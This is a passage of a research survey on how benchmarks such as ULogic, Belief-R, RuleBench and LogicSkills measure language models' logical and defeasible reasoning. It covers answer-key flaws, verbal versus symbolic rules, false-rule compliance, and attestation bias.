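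Suppression occurs even when the instructions define "logically follows" to mean that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, which suggests that people aren't just judging how likely the conclusion is. Cariani and Rips attribute suppression to how people interpret "if". In their theory, "if she has an essay, she will study late" is true if she studies late in every relevant situation in which she has an essay. Mentioning the library's opening hours makes situations in which it is closed relevant too, and she doesn't study late in those, so the sentence is no longer true. On this account, people withdraw the conclusion because they no longer accept the first premise, and their reasoning may still be strictly logical.

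Neth and Beller (1999), in *How Knowledge Interferes with Reasoning*, develop the older idea that people who seem to reason badly may be adding premises from their background knowledge. Nobody has to state these premises. Cariani and Rips mention experiments in which people saw only a basic argument and rejected it more often if it brought exceptions to mind, though the results of such experiments vary more. GPT-4's remark about recipes and techniques looks like an added premise of this kind.

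Byrne's participants received the if-sentence as a premise, so in classical logic the conclusion still followed, and withdrawing it was a mistake. In ULogic, by contrast, the task is to judge whether the if-sentence itself is correct, so a missing requirement is a good reason to reject it, even in classical logic.

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder compared more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks in which two causes can produce one effect. Most of the models reasoned more by rule than people did, and people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. GPT-4 similarly allowed for other requirements in the cooking rule, but its answer counted as an error under the answer key.

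### Later models and withdrawn conclusions

In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) turned Byrne's experiment into a dataset called Belief-R and tested about 30 language models on it. The model reads an if-sentence and a fact, then a second if-sentence, and chooses between a conclusion, its opposite and "may or may not". Five annotators decided whether each second if-sentence adds a requirement or only another reason. The correct answer is "may or may not" if it adds a requirement, and the first conclusion if it adds only another reason. Wilie and colleagues kept the roughly 65% of questions on which at least four annotators agreed.

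They scored each model by the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of question, and the best models reached only about 50%. But the questions ask what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises were true. In classical logic, the first conclusion still follows after any additional premise. A model that followed classical logic perfectly would therefore get every question right where the conclusion should stand and every question wrong where it should change, for an average of 50%. So would a model that always withdrew its conclusion:

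| Policy | Conclusion should change | Conclusion should stand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow classical logic | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answer "may or may not" | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Belief-R thus has the reverse of ULogic's problem with the cooking rule. Belief-R's question is strict but its answer key is based on everyday reasoning, whereas in ULogic, GPT-4 applied a strict standard to a question about what is likely. Many of the smaller models almost never withdrew a conclusion. Classical logic also requires keeping the conclusion, but the models' behavior may have another cause. The larger models did withdraw conclusions, but those that did so more often when they should also tended to do so when they shouldn't. This is better evidence of a real difficulty, because neither the strict nor the everyday standard justifies withdrawing a conclusion when given another reason for it.

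Using a program to compute the answer key can avoid disagreements about everyday meaning. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used generated conversations about default rules with invented words, so that models could not rely on what they knew about birds or libraries. Each turn adds a fact, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether a conclusion holds. On default rules, when GPT-5.1 had already accepted a conclusion, it was right 97% of the time if the new fact supported the conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time if the new fact defeated it, because it almost always kept its answer.

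GPT-5-mini correctly classified defeating facts as weakening the conclusion in 95.4% of cases, but gave the right new answer in only 20.3%. Sadhu and colleagues regard this as a failure to act on something the model has recognised. They may be right, but in everyday reasoning evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so "weaker, but still yes" is not a contradiction. In DERELAB, however, an exception defeats the conclusion outright. Qwen3-32B seems to have inferred this when it could reason at length, which cut the gap between its accuracy on supporting and defeating facts from 67 points to about 1. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how often people would give the computed answers.

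Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, used a task whose answer key isn't open to such doubts. The model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is the right choice. When the researchers withdraw B's priority, B is still the right choice because of the score. In other cases another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal. The table shows the average accuracy of ten open models after the withdrawal.

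| | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Brief reasoning first | 74.5% | 91.8% |

All the models' first answers were right. But when they had to answer immediately, they gave up a correct answer more than half the time just because one of the reasons for it was gone. This is wrong on any reading of the question. GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake and kept conclusions it should have given up, so models are not consistently too cautious or too confident. Park and colleagues also tested only fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may do better.

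### Positive and negative conclusions

Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct did clearly better on rules with positive conclusions, such as "can drive", than on rules with negative ones, such as "cannot eat". They suggest this is because the models' training data contain more positive statements, but the answer key may also explain part of the gap.

How ULogic was built may have contributed. The instructions to GPT-4 ruled out negative words in premises, and a later check removed rules with a negative word in both the premise and the conclusion. This excludes rules such as "if a person does not have the licence that a vehicle requires, the person cannot drive it". Such rules are among the safest with a negative conclusion, because lacking one requirement is enough to rule something out. Many of the remaining negative conclusions depend on allergies or laws,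 where "cannot" often means "should not". In one ULogic example, a person who is allergic to a material cannot hold furniture made from it. A model has good reason to reject this rule, but doing so lowers its score on negative conclusions.

But some of the answer key's positive rules are also weak, because they treat one required skill or licence as enough. A strict respondent should reject those too, which would reduce the advantage of positive conclusions. The comparison also mixes subjects, because the rules about locations and people's needs have no negated versions. The key could explain some of the imbalance, but the published averages don't show how much, or even whether its overall effect favours positive conclusions.

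Matched rules would give a clearer answer:

```
Old enough to drive  →  can drive       (the person may never have learned)
Too young to drive   →  cannot drive    (true if "can" means "may legally")
```

The second rule, which is negative, is the safer of the two. If a model accepted the first rule and rejected the second when "can" means "may legally", the answer key could not explain its preference for the positive conclusion.

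Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce GPT-4's imbalance by changing the prompt so that it reasoned before answering. In one version, GPT-4 wrote one sentence of reasoning and then its answer. In the other, it wrote three different thoughts, drew an answer from each and took a majority vote. Both prompts reduced the imbalance, but they also lowered accuracy on both positive and negative conclusions.

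The answer key could explain this result. A model that reasons first may think of exceptions and so reject more rules that the key counts as correct. Asking for three different thoughts may even encourage it to look for objections. If GPT-4 then found more gaps in the positive rules, its scores on those rules would fall further and the imbalance would shrink. The published scores do not show whether its additional rejections were sensible.

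Kirkpatrick and Sterken found a similar drop using an answer key that better matched the questions. They asked explicitly for default inferences and counted default conclusions as correct. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.5% to about 81% when it reasoned before answering. Among all models that had scored above 75% without reasoning, the average drop was about 11 points. The researchers read the wrong answers from three models, including GPT-4, and found that the models often treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or required conclusions to follow deductively. Some answers relied too heavily on statistics, and others contained good reasoning but a conclusion that did not fit it. These were real mistakes because the questions had asked for default inferences.

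GPT-4 could have made the same mistakes in ULogic, which is another plausible explanation for its lower scores besides a flawed answer key. But reasoning before answering doesn't lower every model's scores. In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test, two versions of GPT-4o improved by 5 and 17 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed.

### What a sound answer key needs

An answer key should state which reading it uses, and the question should ask for the same one. *RULEBREAKERS* (2024), a test of reasoning that departs from formal logic, openly bases its key on how people typically reason. Suppose Lív caught either a goose or an insect, and she did not catch an insect. The correct answer is that she caught a goose. If "bird" replaces "insect", the correct answer is "nothing follows", because a goose is a bird and the premises contradict each other. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from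 contradictory premises, so a model that applies it still loses credit, but readers can see why from the key's stated basis.

For everyday rules, the key could give one answer for each reading. The following labels are plausible for rules discussed so far:

| Rule | Must the conclusion be true? | Is it normally true? |
|---|---|---|
| A town in a region lies in any larger region that contains it | Yes | Yes |
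| A person allergic to a substance cannot safely eat a food that contains it | No | Yes |
| A person who owns a vehicle can drive it | No | Yes |
| A person whose job requires a skill can cook a food that requires it | No | Undetermined, depends on the skill |

"Normally" still needs a definition. A conclusion that is true in 66% of cases, as in the earlier example of a long chain of defaults, counts as correct if the threshold is 50% and incorrect if it is 90%. Graded labels can record how likely the conclusion is. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026), 128 people and four models, including GPT-5, rated how likely something was on a scale from 0 to 7, with the same instructions for people and models. Similar ratings for ULogic's rules would show whether a model that rejects the cooking rule rates it as very unlikely or just below the threshold. They would also preserve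 disagreement among annotators, which a yes-or-no key hides.

Respondents also need a way to say that the premise does not settle whether the conclusion is true. If the options were "the conclusion follows", "its opposite follows" and "undetermined", a strict respondent could get credit, instead of a zero, for seeing that owning a vehicle does not settle whether the owner can drive. But if "undetermined" were the correct answer for most of the rules, a model could score well by always choosing it. If each answer were correct for a third of the rules, that model would score 33%, the same as random guessing.

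## Verbal and symbolic versions of the same rule

Every rule in ULogic has a verbal form in English and a symbolic form in Prolog notation. The two forms mean the same thing, so anyone who understands the rule and can read the notation should give the same answer to both. A model that answers differently has either misread one form or relied on something other than the logic, such as how familiar the English sentence sounds.

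Here is the allergy rule in both forms, followed by a version in which every name is a meaningless letter:

```
Verbal:       If Food Y contains Substance Z and Person X is allergic
              to Substance Z, Person X cannot eat Food Y.

Symbolic:     CanNotEat(Person X, Food Y) :-
                  Contains(Food Y, Substance Z),
                  AllergicTo(Person X, Substance Z).

Meaningless:  P(A x, B y) :- Q(B y, C z), R(A x, C z).
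```

### What else changes with the notation

Models have read far more English than Prolog, so a lower score on symbolic rules may only show a lack of practice. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, trained two small models on logic problems in English and in several formal notations. On one dataset, the smaller model scored 0.35 out of 1 with a compact notation made mostly of plus and minus signs, but only 0.13 with English. The larger model did better with English, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.46 for the compact notation. On a second dataset with more training examples, the compact notation was among the worst for both models. The first dataset had only 61 test problems, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but no single notation was best for every model and dataset.

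The two versions also differ in length. Symbolic rules have fewer words, but models often split rare symbols into several tokens, so the symbolic version is not always shorter in tokens. The order of the parts can differ too. Prolog puts the conclusion first, so a model reading from left to right processes "cannot eat" before the condition about an allergy.

Stating a symbolic rule in English can add or remove ambiguity. "If a person is allergic to a substance and a food contains a substance, the person cannot eat it" doesn't specify whether the two substances are the same or whether "it" is the food. ULogic's verbal rules avoid both ambiguities by keeping the letters X, Y and Z, but this makes the sentences unnatural. In other cases the English is clearer. "Age Z1 is bigger than Age Z2" shows which age is bigger, while BiggerThan(Age Z1, Age Z2) shows this only to readers who know the convention.

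The two forms may suggest different standards of correctness. An English sentence about what people cannot eat sounds like a statement about what normally happens, while logical notation suggests a rule that holds for all X, Y and Z without exception. A careful reader could therefore accept the allergy rule in English and reject it in symbols.

### Names that still mean something

The symbolic form keeps the English vocabulary. CanNotEat, AllergicTo and Contains are English words run together, so a model could associate the rule with allergies and not eating even if it ignored the punctuation. Symbolic rules therefore do little to prevent a model from relying on word association.

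Meaningless names are a stronger test, but they also change the task. Nobody can judge whether "P if Q and R" is correct without knowing what P, Q and R stand for. A researcher can solve this by adding a glossary that defines, for example, R(x, z) as "x is allergic to z". The model then has to look up each name and keep track of the variables before it can use what it learned about allergies in training.

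Another solution is to ask only about consequences that hold whatever the names mean, such as the longer rule formed by chaining two strict rules. These questions test command of the logic without testing knowledge of food.

### Steady scores and falling scores

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about equally well on verbal and symbolic rules, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct did much worse on the symbolic ones. They suggest that the GPT-3.5 models have trouble generalising beyond natural language and that OpenAI probably optimised GPT-4 for reading symbols. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote ULogic's rules in both forms at once, so the predicate names are ones GPT-4 would choose, whereas the other models had to interpret them.

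GPT-4's steady scores show that the notation had little or no effect on its performance on average. The model may still have relied on word associations instead of logic, since the predicate names offer the same associations in both forms. It may also have answered some rules differently in the two forms. As with Jiang and Zhai's reworded questions, answers that changed from right to wrong could be offset by others that changed from wrong to right, so researchers would have to compare the answers rule by rule.

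A fall like that of the GPT-3.5 models is also hard to interpret, because they may have understood the rules but misread the notation. One way to check is to test separately whether a model can translate between English and logic.

### Translating a sentence and judging an argument

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests translation separately from two other skills. In the translation task, the model turns an English sentence into a logical formula, using a list of symbols and their meanings. In the judging task, it decides which of six conclusions follows from several English premises. In the last task, it receives an invalid argument in symbols and must build a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

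A countermodel refutes a rule like the broken version of the allergy rule, in which the person is allergic to one substance and the food contains another. If Ana is allergic to peanuts, the rice contains starch, and Ana can eat the rice, both parts of the premise are true and the conclusion is false.

A theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, scored the translations and countermodels. It accepted any formula equivalent to the correct one and any countermodel that worked. The table shows five of the ten models, and its judging and translation scores are for English sentences.

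| Model | Judging | Translating | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 85% | 89% |
| o3 | 99% | 94% | 99% |

The first three models judged arguments well but were much worse at translating them into logic, and worse still at showing why an invalid argument fails. So a model can do well on verbal arguments even if it can't translate them reliably. Qwen3-32B and o3, which were trained to reason at length before answering, were strong at all three tasks.

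Part of the gap between judging and translating may come from the instructions, because the translation prompt allowed only a formula as the answer, while the other prompts let models reason in writing first. That difference can't explain the low countermodel scores. About half of the wrong translations were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, so punctuation errors explain only some of the failures.

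Rabern and colleagues also tried to improve judging by teaching the other two skills. Training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 100,000 translations raised its translation accuracy from 8% to 95%, but its accuracy at judging arguments rose only from 37% to 40%. When they trained it on countermodels as well, its judging accuracy fell to 21%, mainly because it often failed to choose any of the six conclusions. When it did choose one, its accuracy was about the same as before.

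Given these results, GPT-3.5's lower scores on ULogic's symbolic rules could come solely from trouble reading the symbols. GPT-4's equal scores on the verbal and symbolic versions don't show that it translated the English into logic, because models can judge English arguments correctly without being able to translate them. In LogicSkills, replacing the English nouns and verbs with nonsense words changed average scores by less than two points, so familiar subject matter had little effect.

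### Rules supplied in words or in logic

In RuleBench, Sun and colleagues put the rule in the prompt, so the model does not have to judge whether it is true. The questions come from ULogic and five other existing collections, which cover family relationships, harmful texts, science, mathematics and Chinese criminal law. The model receives the right rule either alone or with two or 30 distractors, which are correct rules on the same subject that don't apply to the question. The rules are either in ordinary language (Chinese for criminal law, English for the rest) or in first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

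The table shows accuracy on the ULogic questions.

| Model | 2 distractors, English | 2 distractors, logic | 30 distractors, English | 30 distractors, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 70.6% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.5% | 66.1% | 80.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.5% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 86.7% |
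| Yi 1.5 6B | 82.8% | 81.9% | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 83.9% | 79.0% | 60.0% | 60.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same in every condition, but it had written the questions, so they may have been unusually easy for it to match to the rules. GPT-4o, a newer model, scored seven points lower when the rules were written in logic rather than in words with 30 distractors, and almost nine points lower with two. With around a thousand questions, gaps of that size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

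GPT-4o also did worse with two distractors than with 30, which is odd because it had fewer rules to search when there were only two. The answer format may have contributed to its low scores. Besides "True" and "False", the prompt offered five ways to avoid a verdict, including "NotSure" and "NeedMoreInfo", and a model that often chose these could lose many points. That would not explain why GPT-4o did worse with two distractors than with 30, unless the shorter list made it choose them more often.

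Across all six collections and seven models, models scored higher with rules in ordinary language in 57 of 84 comparisons and higher with rules in logic in 22, with five ties. Mathematics was the main exception. There, four of the seven models did slightly better with logic, both with two distractors and with 30. Sun and colleagues conclude that models work better with rules in ordinary language, probably because they were trained on so much of it.

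Some of the advantage may come from bad translations, though. ChatGPT translated the rules into logic for several of the collections, and the worked example that Sun and colleagues showed it for the collection of harmful texts does not match the English. The English rule covers texts that promote white supremacy, glorify hate crimes or contain language targeting marginalised groups, but the logical version requires the text to promote something in all three cases. A text that glorifies a hate crime without promoting anything therefore fits only the English rule. This matters less for ULogic, whose rules had a symbolic form from the start.

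Supplying a rule helped most where the models could not have guessed the answer. GPT-4o put 47% of the harmful texts in the right category without a rule and 99% with the right rule. The gains were small on commonsense questions, so high scores on ULogic questions could come from either the rule in the prompt or what a model already knew.

### When the supplied rule is false

To tell these apart, Sun and colleagues replaced the rule's conclusion with a random wrong one and counted the replacement as the correct answer. A model that only follows the rule should score the same as before, while one that ignores it and answers from knowledge should score close to zero. For the ULogic questions, the prompt included an instruction to follow the rule strictly even if it was false. The table shows the results with no distractors.

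| Model | True rule | False rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 80% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 99% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 34% |

Mistral 7B did better than GPT-4o when the rules were true, but it followed only about a third of the false rules, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Much of Mistral's success with true rules must therefore have come from something other than the rules. The other models mostly followed the false rules, but every model except GPT-4o scored at least 12 points lower with false rules than with true ones.

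The results for the harmful texts were very different. GPT-4o classified 99.7% of them correctly when the rule was true, but followed the rule in only 8.2% of cases when it was false. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 100% to 12.9%. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, followed the false rules 100% of the time.

Refusals probably do not explain GPT-4o's lower score on false rules in texts with harmful material, though companies train models to avoid such material. Sun and colleagues discarded any answer that contained "sorry" or "cannot", so refusals in those words did not count as errors. Their filter would miss other wordings, such as "I can't help with that", but GPT-4o scored 99.7% on such texts when the rule was true, so the material itself rarely caused refusals that the filter missed. Its score on false rules also rose to 68.4% with two distractors, which would be strange if the texts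 were making it refuse.

GPT-4o's 8.2% is also lower than the 17% expected from picking one of the six categories at random. It was probably choosing the true category instead of following the rule. The scoring may have exaggerated this slightly, since only the last category in an answer counted. A model that applied the false rule and then mentioned the true category would have been marked wrong.

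The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the collections. For the harmful texts, the prompt told models to answer by "choosing the correct rule". If the only rule given is plainly false, there is no correct rule to choose, so ignoring it is sensible. With three rules, "correct" more naturally means the one that fits the text. The ULogic and criminal law prompts told models to follow the rules strictly, and GPT-4o followed 87% and 97% of the false rules, respectively. On family relationships, where the prompt again referred to the correct rule, GPT-4o followed only 37.5% of the false rules, compared with 81% of the true ones. The subjects differ too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference in instructions fits GPT-4o's results better than refusals do.

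In a test with false rules and two distractors, Sun and colleagues also had the models name a rule before applying it. On family relationships and criminal law, where the conditions are long, the models tended to pick the wrong rule. On ULogic and the harmful texts, they more often picked the right rule but then drew a conclusion other than the one it gives. This second error would be expected if the models' knowledge of the world overrode the rule at the last step.

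Training on unrelated rules helped a little. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on invented rules about strings of letters, such as counting the consonants if the string has an even length. With two distractors, its accuracy rose from 40% to 43% on family relationships and from 63% to 67% on criminal law. Training on family relationships raised accuracy on them to 90%, so most of the gain from such training seems specific to the kind of rule the model was trained on.

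### Familiar symbols with new meanings

False rules about food and families can be confusing because models have learned so much about these subjects. Programming languages allow a cleaner test because formal rules define exactly what each instruction does, and researchers can change a definition without contradicting any facts about the world.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a program in a simplified version of C, along with the language's rules, and asked them to work out the final values of the program's variables. They wrote each rule with its premises above a line and its conclusion below it. Under one rule, if the sum of two numbers is a third number, the program may replace the addition with that number.

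Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation. Each model had to choose the right description of a formal rule from five options, and also choose the right rule when given a description. Most of the 11 models got nearly everything right, and the weakest two still scored about 80% to 90% on the harder version.

They then changed the symbols in two ways. In one version, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In the other, the operators and keywords kept their meanings but were written with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. The table shows how many of 162 short human-written programs each model got right.

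| Model | No rules supplied | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |

Both changes require the model to look up the symbols in the rules, but swapping meanings hurt performance far more for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the models struggled mainly because they kept giving familiar symbols their usual meanings, rather than because the notation was strange. They did this even though the rules in the prompt defined the symbols differently and the models could match such rules to descriptions almost perfectly.

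When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, four models that normally answer without long reasoning improved by roughly 40 to 50 points on the ordinary rules, but they still scored 8% or less when the meanings were swapped.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules in a second formal system, which describes the same behaviour in larger steps. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B scored 7% under the first system and 71% under the second, while o3-mini dropped from 63% to 41%. The programs and the swaps were the same, so a model's score can differ greatly between two symbolic versions of the same rules.

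Gemini 2.5 Pro's success did not extend to difficult programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it got 69% right with ordinary rules, 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with unfamiliar symbols. The unfamiliar symbols were rare letters that roughly doubled the number of tokens in these programs, which probably contributed to the lower score. The models tested here date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on all of these tests.

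In ULogic, names and meanings always agree, so a model that relies on the word "CanNotEat" will usually give the same answer as one that uses the logic of the rule. ULogic's symbolic rules therefore cannot show whether a model relies on the word or the logic. A glossary that gave the name CanEat to the relation "cannot eat" would distinguish the two models, as the swapped operators did in the experiment.

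### Looking for a shared representation inside models

Researchers can't tell from answers alone whether a model handles verbal and symbolic rules in the same way, but they can look for evidence in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. If the model represents a rule in the same form whether it is written in English or symbols, the two versions should produce similar patterns in some of these numbers.

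In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) expressed 18 kinds of reasoning, such as syllogisms and sums, in English, Chinese, French, mathematical notation, Python code and a structured step-by-step format, and gave the texts to five small models. They trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of reasoning from a model's activations for one format, then tested it on another. It was right 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The activations for different formats therefore have something in common, but the format affected them much more strongly than the kind of reasoning did.

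Yuan and Su also copied activations from English text into the model while it was reading another format. The model kept 65% to 73% of its ten most likely next tokens when it was reading mathematical notation, but only 16% to 22% when it was reading Python code. They suggest that English is closer to mathematics because both make statements, whereas Python gives instructions. They did not test Prolog, but if they are right, ULogic's Prolog notation may be closer to English than ordinary program code is, because a Prolog rule is also a statement.

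Yuan and Su then narrowed the common part to ten of the 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions in each layer. When they copied only these ten between formats, the model kept 90% to 96% of its output. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because changing so few dimensions leaves most of the activation unchanged, and much of the output should survive anyway.

A shared pattern may also reflect what a text is about more than its logic. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) collected activations for the same proofs in English and in symbols, and looked for directions in which the two sets varied together. Strengthening the activations along these directions while a model reasoned in English improved its accuracy by 1.6 to 11 points on four tests of logic. Random directions gave no consistent gain. The shared directions also helped on exam questions that had not been used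 to find them.

Names and concepts, such as "Tweety" and "bird", contributed most to the shared directions, while negations and words like "every" contributed less. The verbal and symbolic versions of a proof are about the same things, so some of the overlap would exist even if the model reasoned about the two versions in completely different ways. Fang and colleagues found that some individual directions responded mainly to negation or to quantifiers, which suggests that the overlap doesn't come only from shared subject matter.

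Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, came closer to isolating the logic. They used arguments with one if-then rule and one fact, half of them valid, and searched for the fewest directions in a layer that a model needs to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Two were enough in Qwen3-8B and one in Gemma-4-12B. When they removed everything else from the layer, the models still judged 99% of the arguments correctly. Removing only those directions cut accuracy to 51%, about the level of guessing, although the models could still multiply and answer factual questions. The effect was nearly the same with nonsense words and with wordings not used in the search.

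Only one of the 14 wordings looked like notation, with rules such as "if P then W", and it was among those used to find the directions. The experiment therefore does not show whether directions found with English rules alone also work for symbolic ones. One or two directions can hold little information about the steps of an argument, so they may mainly represent the model's judgment that the argument is valid. A model could reach that judgment differently for English and notation but represent it in the same directions.

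Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, separated checking the condition from producing the answer for a simpler kind of rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They copied activations between prompts in which the truth of the condition and the correct word pointed to different answers. In three models and six languages, a band of middle layers encoded whether the condition was true, regardless of the answer word. The step from there to the answer did not generalise in the same way, since directions that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". So a model can check a condition in a fairly general way and still depend on particular words to give the answer.

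All of these experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and none used typed rules like ULogic's. A direct test would find the directions that a model needs to judge everyday rules in English, then remove them while the model judges the same rules in Prolog notation. If its accuracy fell to chance but it could still translate the notation, its judgments of the two forms would depend on a common part of the model. Researchers would have to repeat the test layer by layer, starting before the verdict appears, to learn whether that part holds the reasoning or only the verdict.

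## Ruling out memory and word association

A model can judge the allergy rule correctly in both English and Prolog notation without following its logic, because both forms contain the same words. It may remember the rule or its conclusion from training. It may rely on how common the words are. Or it may match tone, pairing a premise that sounds bad ("allergic") with a conclusion that sounds bad ("cannot"). Each shortcut needs its own control:

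| Shortcut | Why it gives the right answer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model has read that people cannot eat what they are allergic to | Use placeholders or invented names, or keep the conclusion and replace the premise with an unrelated one |
| Word frequency | "Allergic" is rarer than "eat", and valid inferences often lead from rarer words to more common ones | Include valid rules that lead from common words to rarer ones |
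| Tone | "Allergic" and "cannot" both sound negative | Change the premise so that the rule fails but the tone stays the same |

ULogic's twins do not detect tone matching, because a model gets full credit for pairing "allergic" with "cannot eat" just because both sound negative. The same happens with positive rules, where having a skill and being able to cook both sound positive. Wang and colleagues' filter against doubly negative rules did not help, apparently because it did not count "allergic" as a negative word. The twins are better at detecting reliance on word frequency, because adding "not" hardly changes how common the other words are.

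### Known conclusions and unrelated premises

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, Google's PaLM-540B and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They used pairs of statements about the same two things, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The first entails the second, but not vice versa. The prompt contained four worked examples with explanations.

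McKenna and colleagues first gave each model the conclusion alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the premise with an unrelated one about the same things, such as that George Bush resided in Texas, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The correct answer was almost always no, but a model was about twice as likely to answer yes if it had labelled the conclusion true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). They call this tendency to accept a conclusion because it is already known or familiar, regardless of the premise, attestation bias.

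The unrelated premises are essential to this result because, with the original premises, true conclusions might follow more often than false ones, and a model that reasoned well would show the same pattern. However, McKenna and colleagues checked the new premises by hand and found that 9.6% did entail the conclusion. That is probably too few to explain a doubling, unless most of them came with well-known conclusions.

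McKenna and colleagues also kept the premises and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any place and any food. In one version they used typed placeholders, such as "location X" and "food Y". In two others they used real names of the same types, drawn from either the rarest 5% or the most common 5% in a large news collection. The table shows recall, the share of valid inferences that each model accepted.

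| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68% | 67% | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 76% | 67% | 55% |
| PaLM-540B | 76% | 51% | 59% | 52% |

The logic is the same in every column, so a model that used only the logic would have the same recall throughout. But GPT-3.5 missed 8% of the valid inferences with the original names and 45% with common ones. Precision, the share of accepted inferences that were valid, changed by at most 7 points, so the models mainly became less likely to accept an inference.

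Common names hurt performance more than rare ones in all three models. McKenna and colleagues conclude that a model uses names to retrieve what it has memorised, and that extensive training on something makes it harder for the model to reason about it in a new situation. The models may also have identified the new conclusions as false. A model with information about Helsinki has grounds to reject the claim that the city exports Granny Smith apples, but it probably has too little information to reject the same claim about an obscure place. Rejecting the inference for that reason would still be attestation bias, but towards answering no. Instructing the models to ignore what they knew made little difference.

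ULogic uses typed variables as placeholders. PaLM accepted fewer valid inferences with placeholders than with rare names, which suggests that placeholders themselves make the task harder.

### Common words and rare words

Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and many valid inferences go from the specific to the general. For example, if someone sprints, they run, and if whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol, it contains alcohol. A model could therefore often get the direction of an inference right by labeling it valid whenever the premise uses rarer words than the conclusion.

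McKenna and colleagues tested whether the frequency of phrases affects models' answers. They used unrelated premises and placeholders, so that neither logic nor memory of particular facts could justify answering yes. They estimated how common each phrase was from Google's counts of words in books, and excluded the third of premise-conclusion pairs whose frequencies were most similar. The models wrongly accepted a conclusion 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise was rarer than the conclusion as when it was more common.

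The effect was weaker with the original names. McKenna and colleagues suggest that models use memory when they can and otherwise rely more on the predicates. If so, typed variables only partly solve the problem for a rule base such as ULogic, because they prevent models from using memory but encourage the shortcut based on the predicates.

### Attestation bias in newer models

Researchers can measure how much attestation bias inflates a score by dividing a test into items where the bias leads to the right answer and items where it leads to the wrong one. The bias helps with "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube", which is valid and has a well-known conclusion. It hurts with the reverse inference, "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube", because the conclusion is just as well known but does not follow.

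In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated this comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The table combines their results with those of McKenna and colleagues. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a baseline with no skill, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Names, bias helps | Names, bias hurts | Placeholders, bias helps | Placeholders, bias hurts |
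|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 66 | 8 | 52 | 34 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 32 | 58 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 (older version) | 85 | 11 | 67 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81 | 0 | 70 | 2 |

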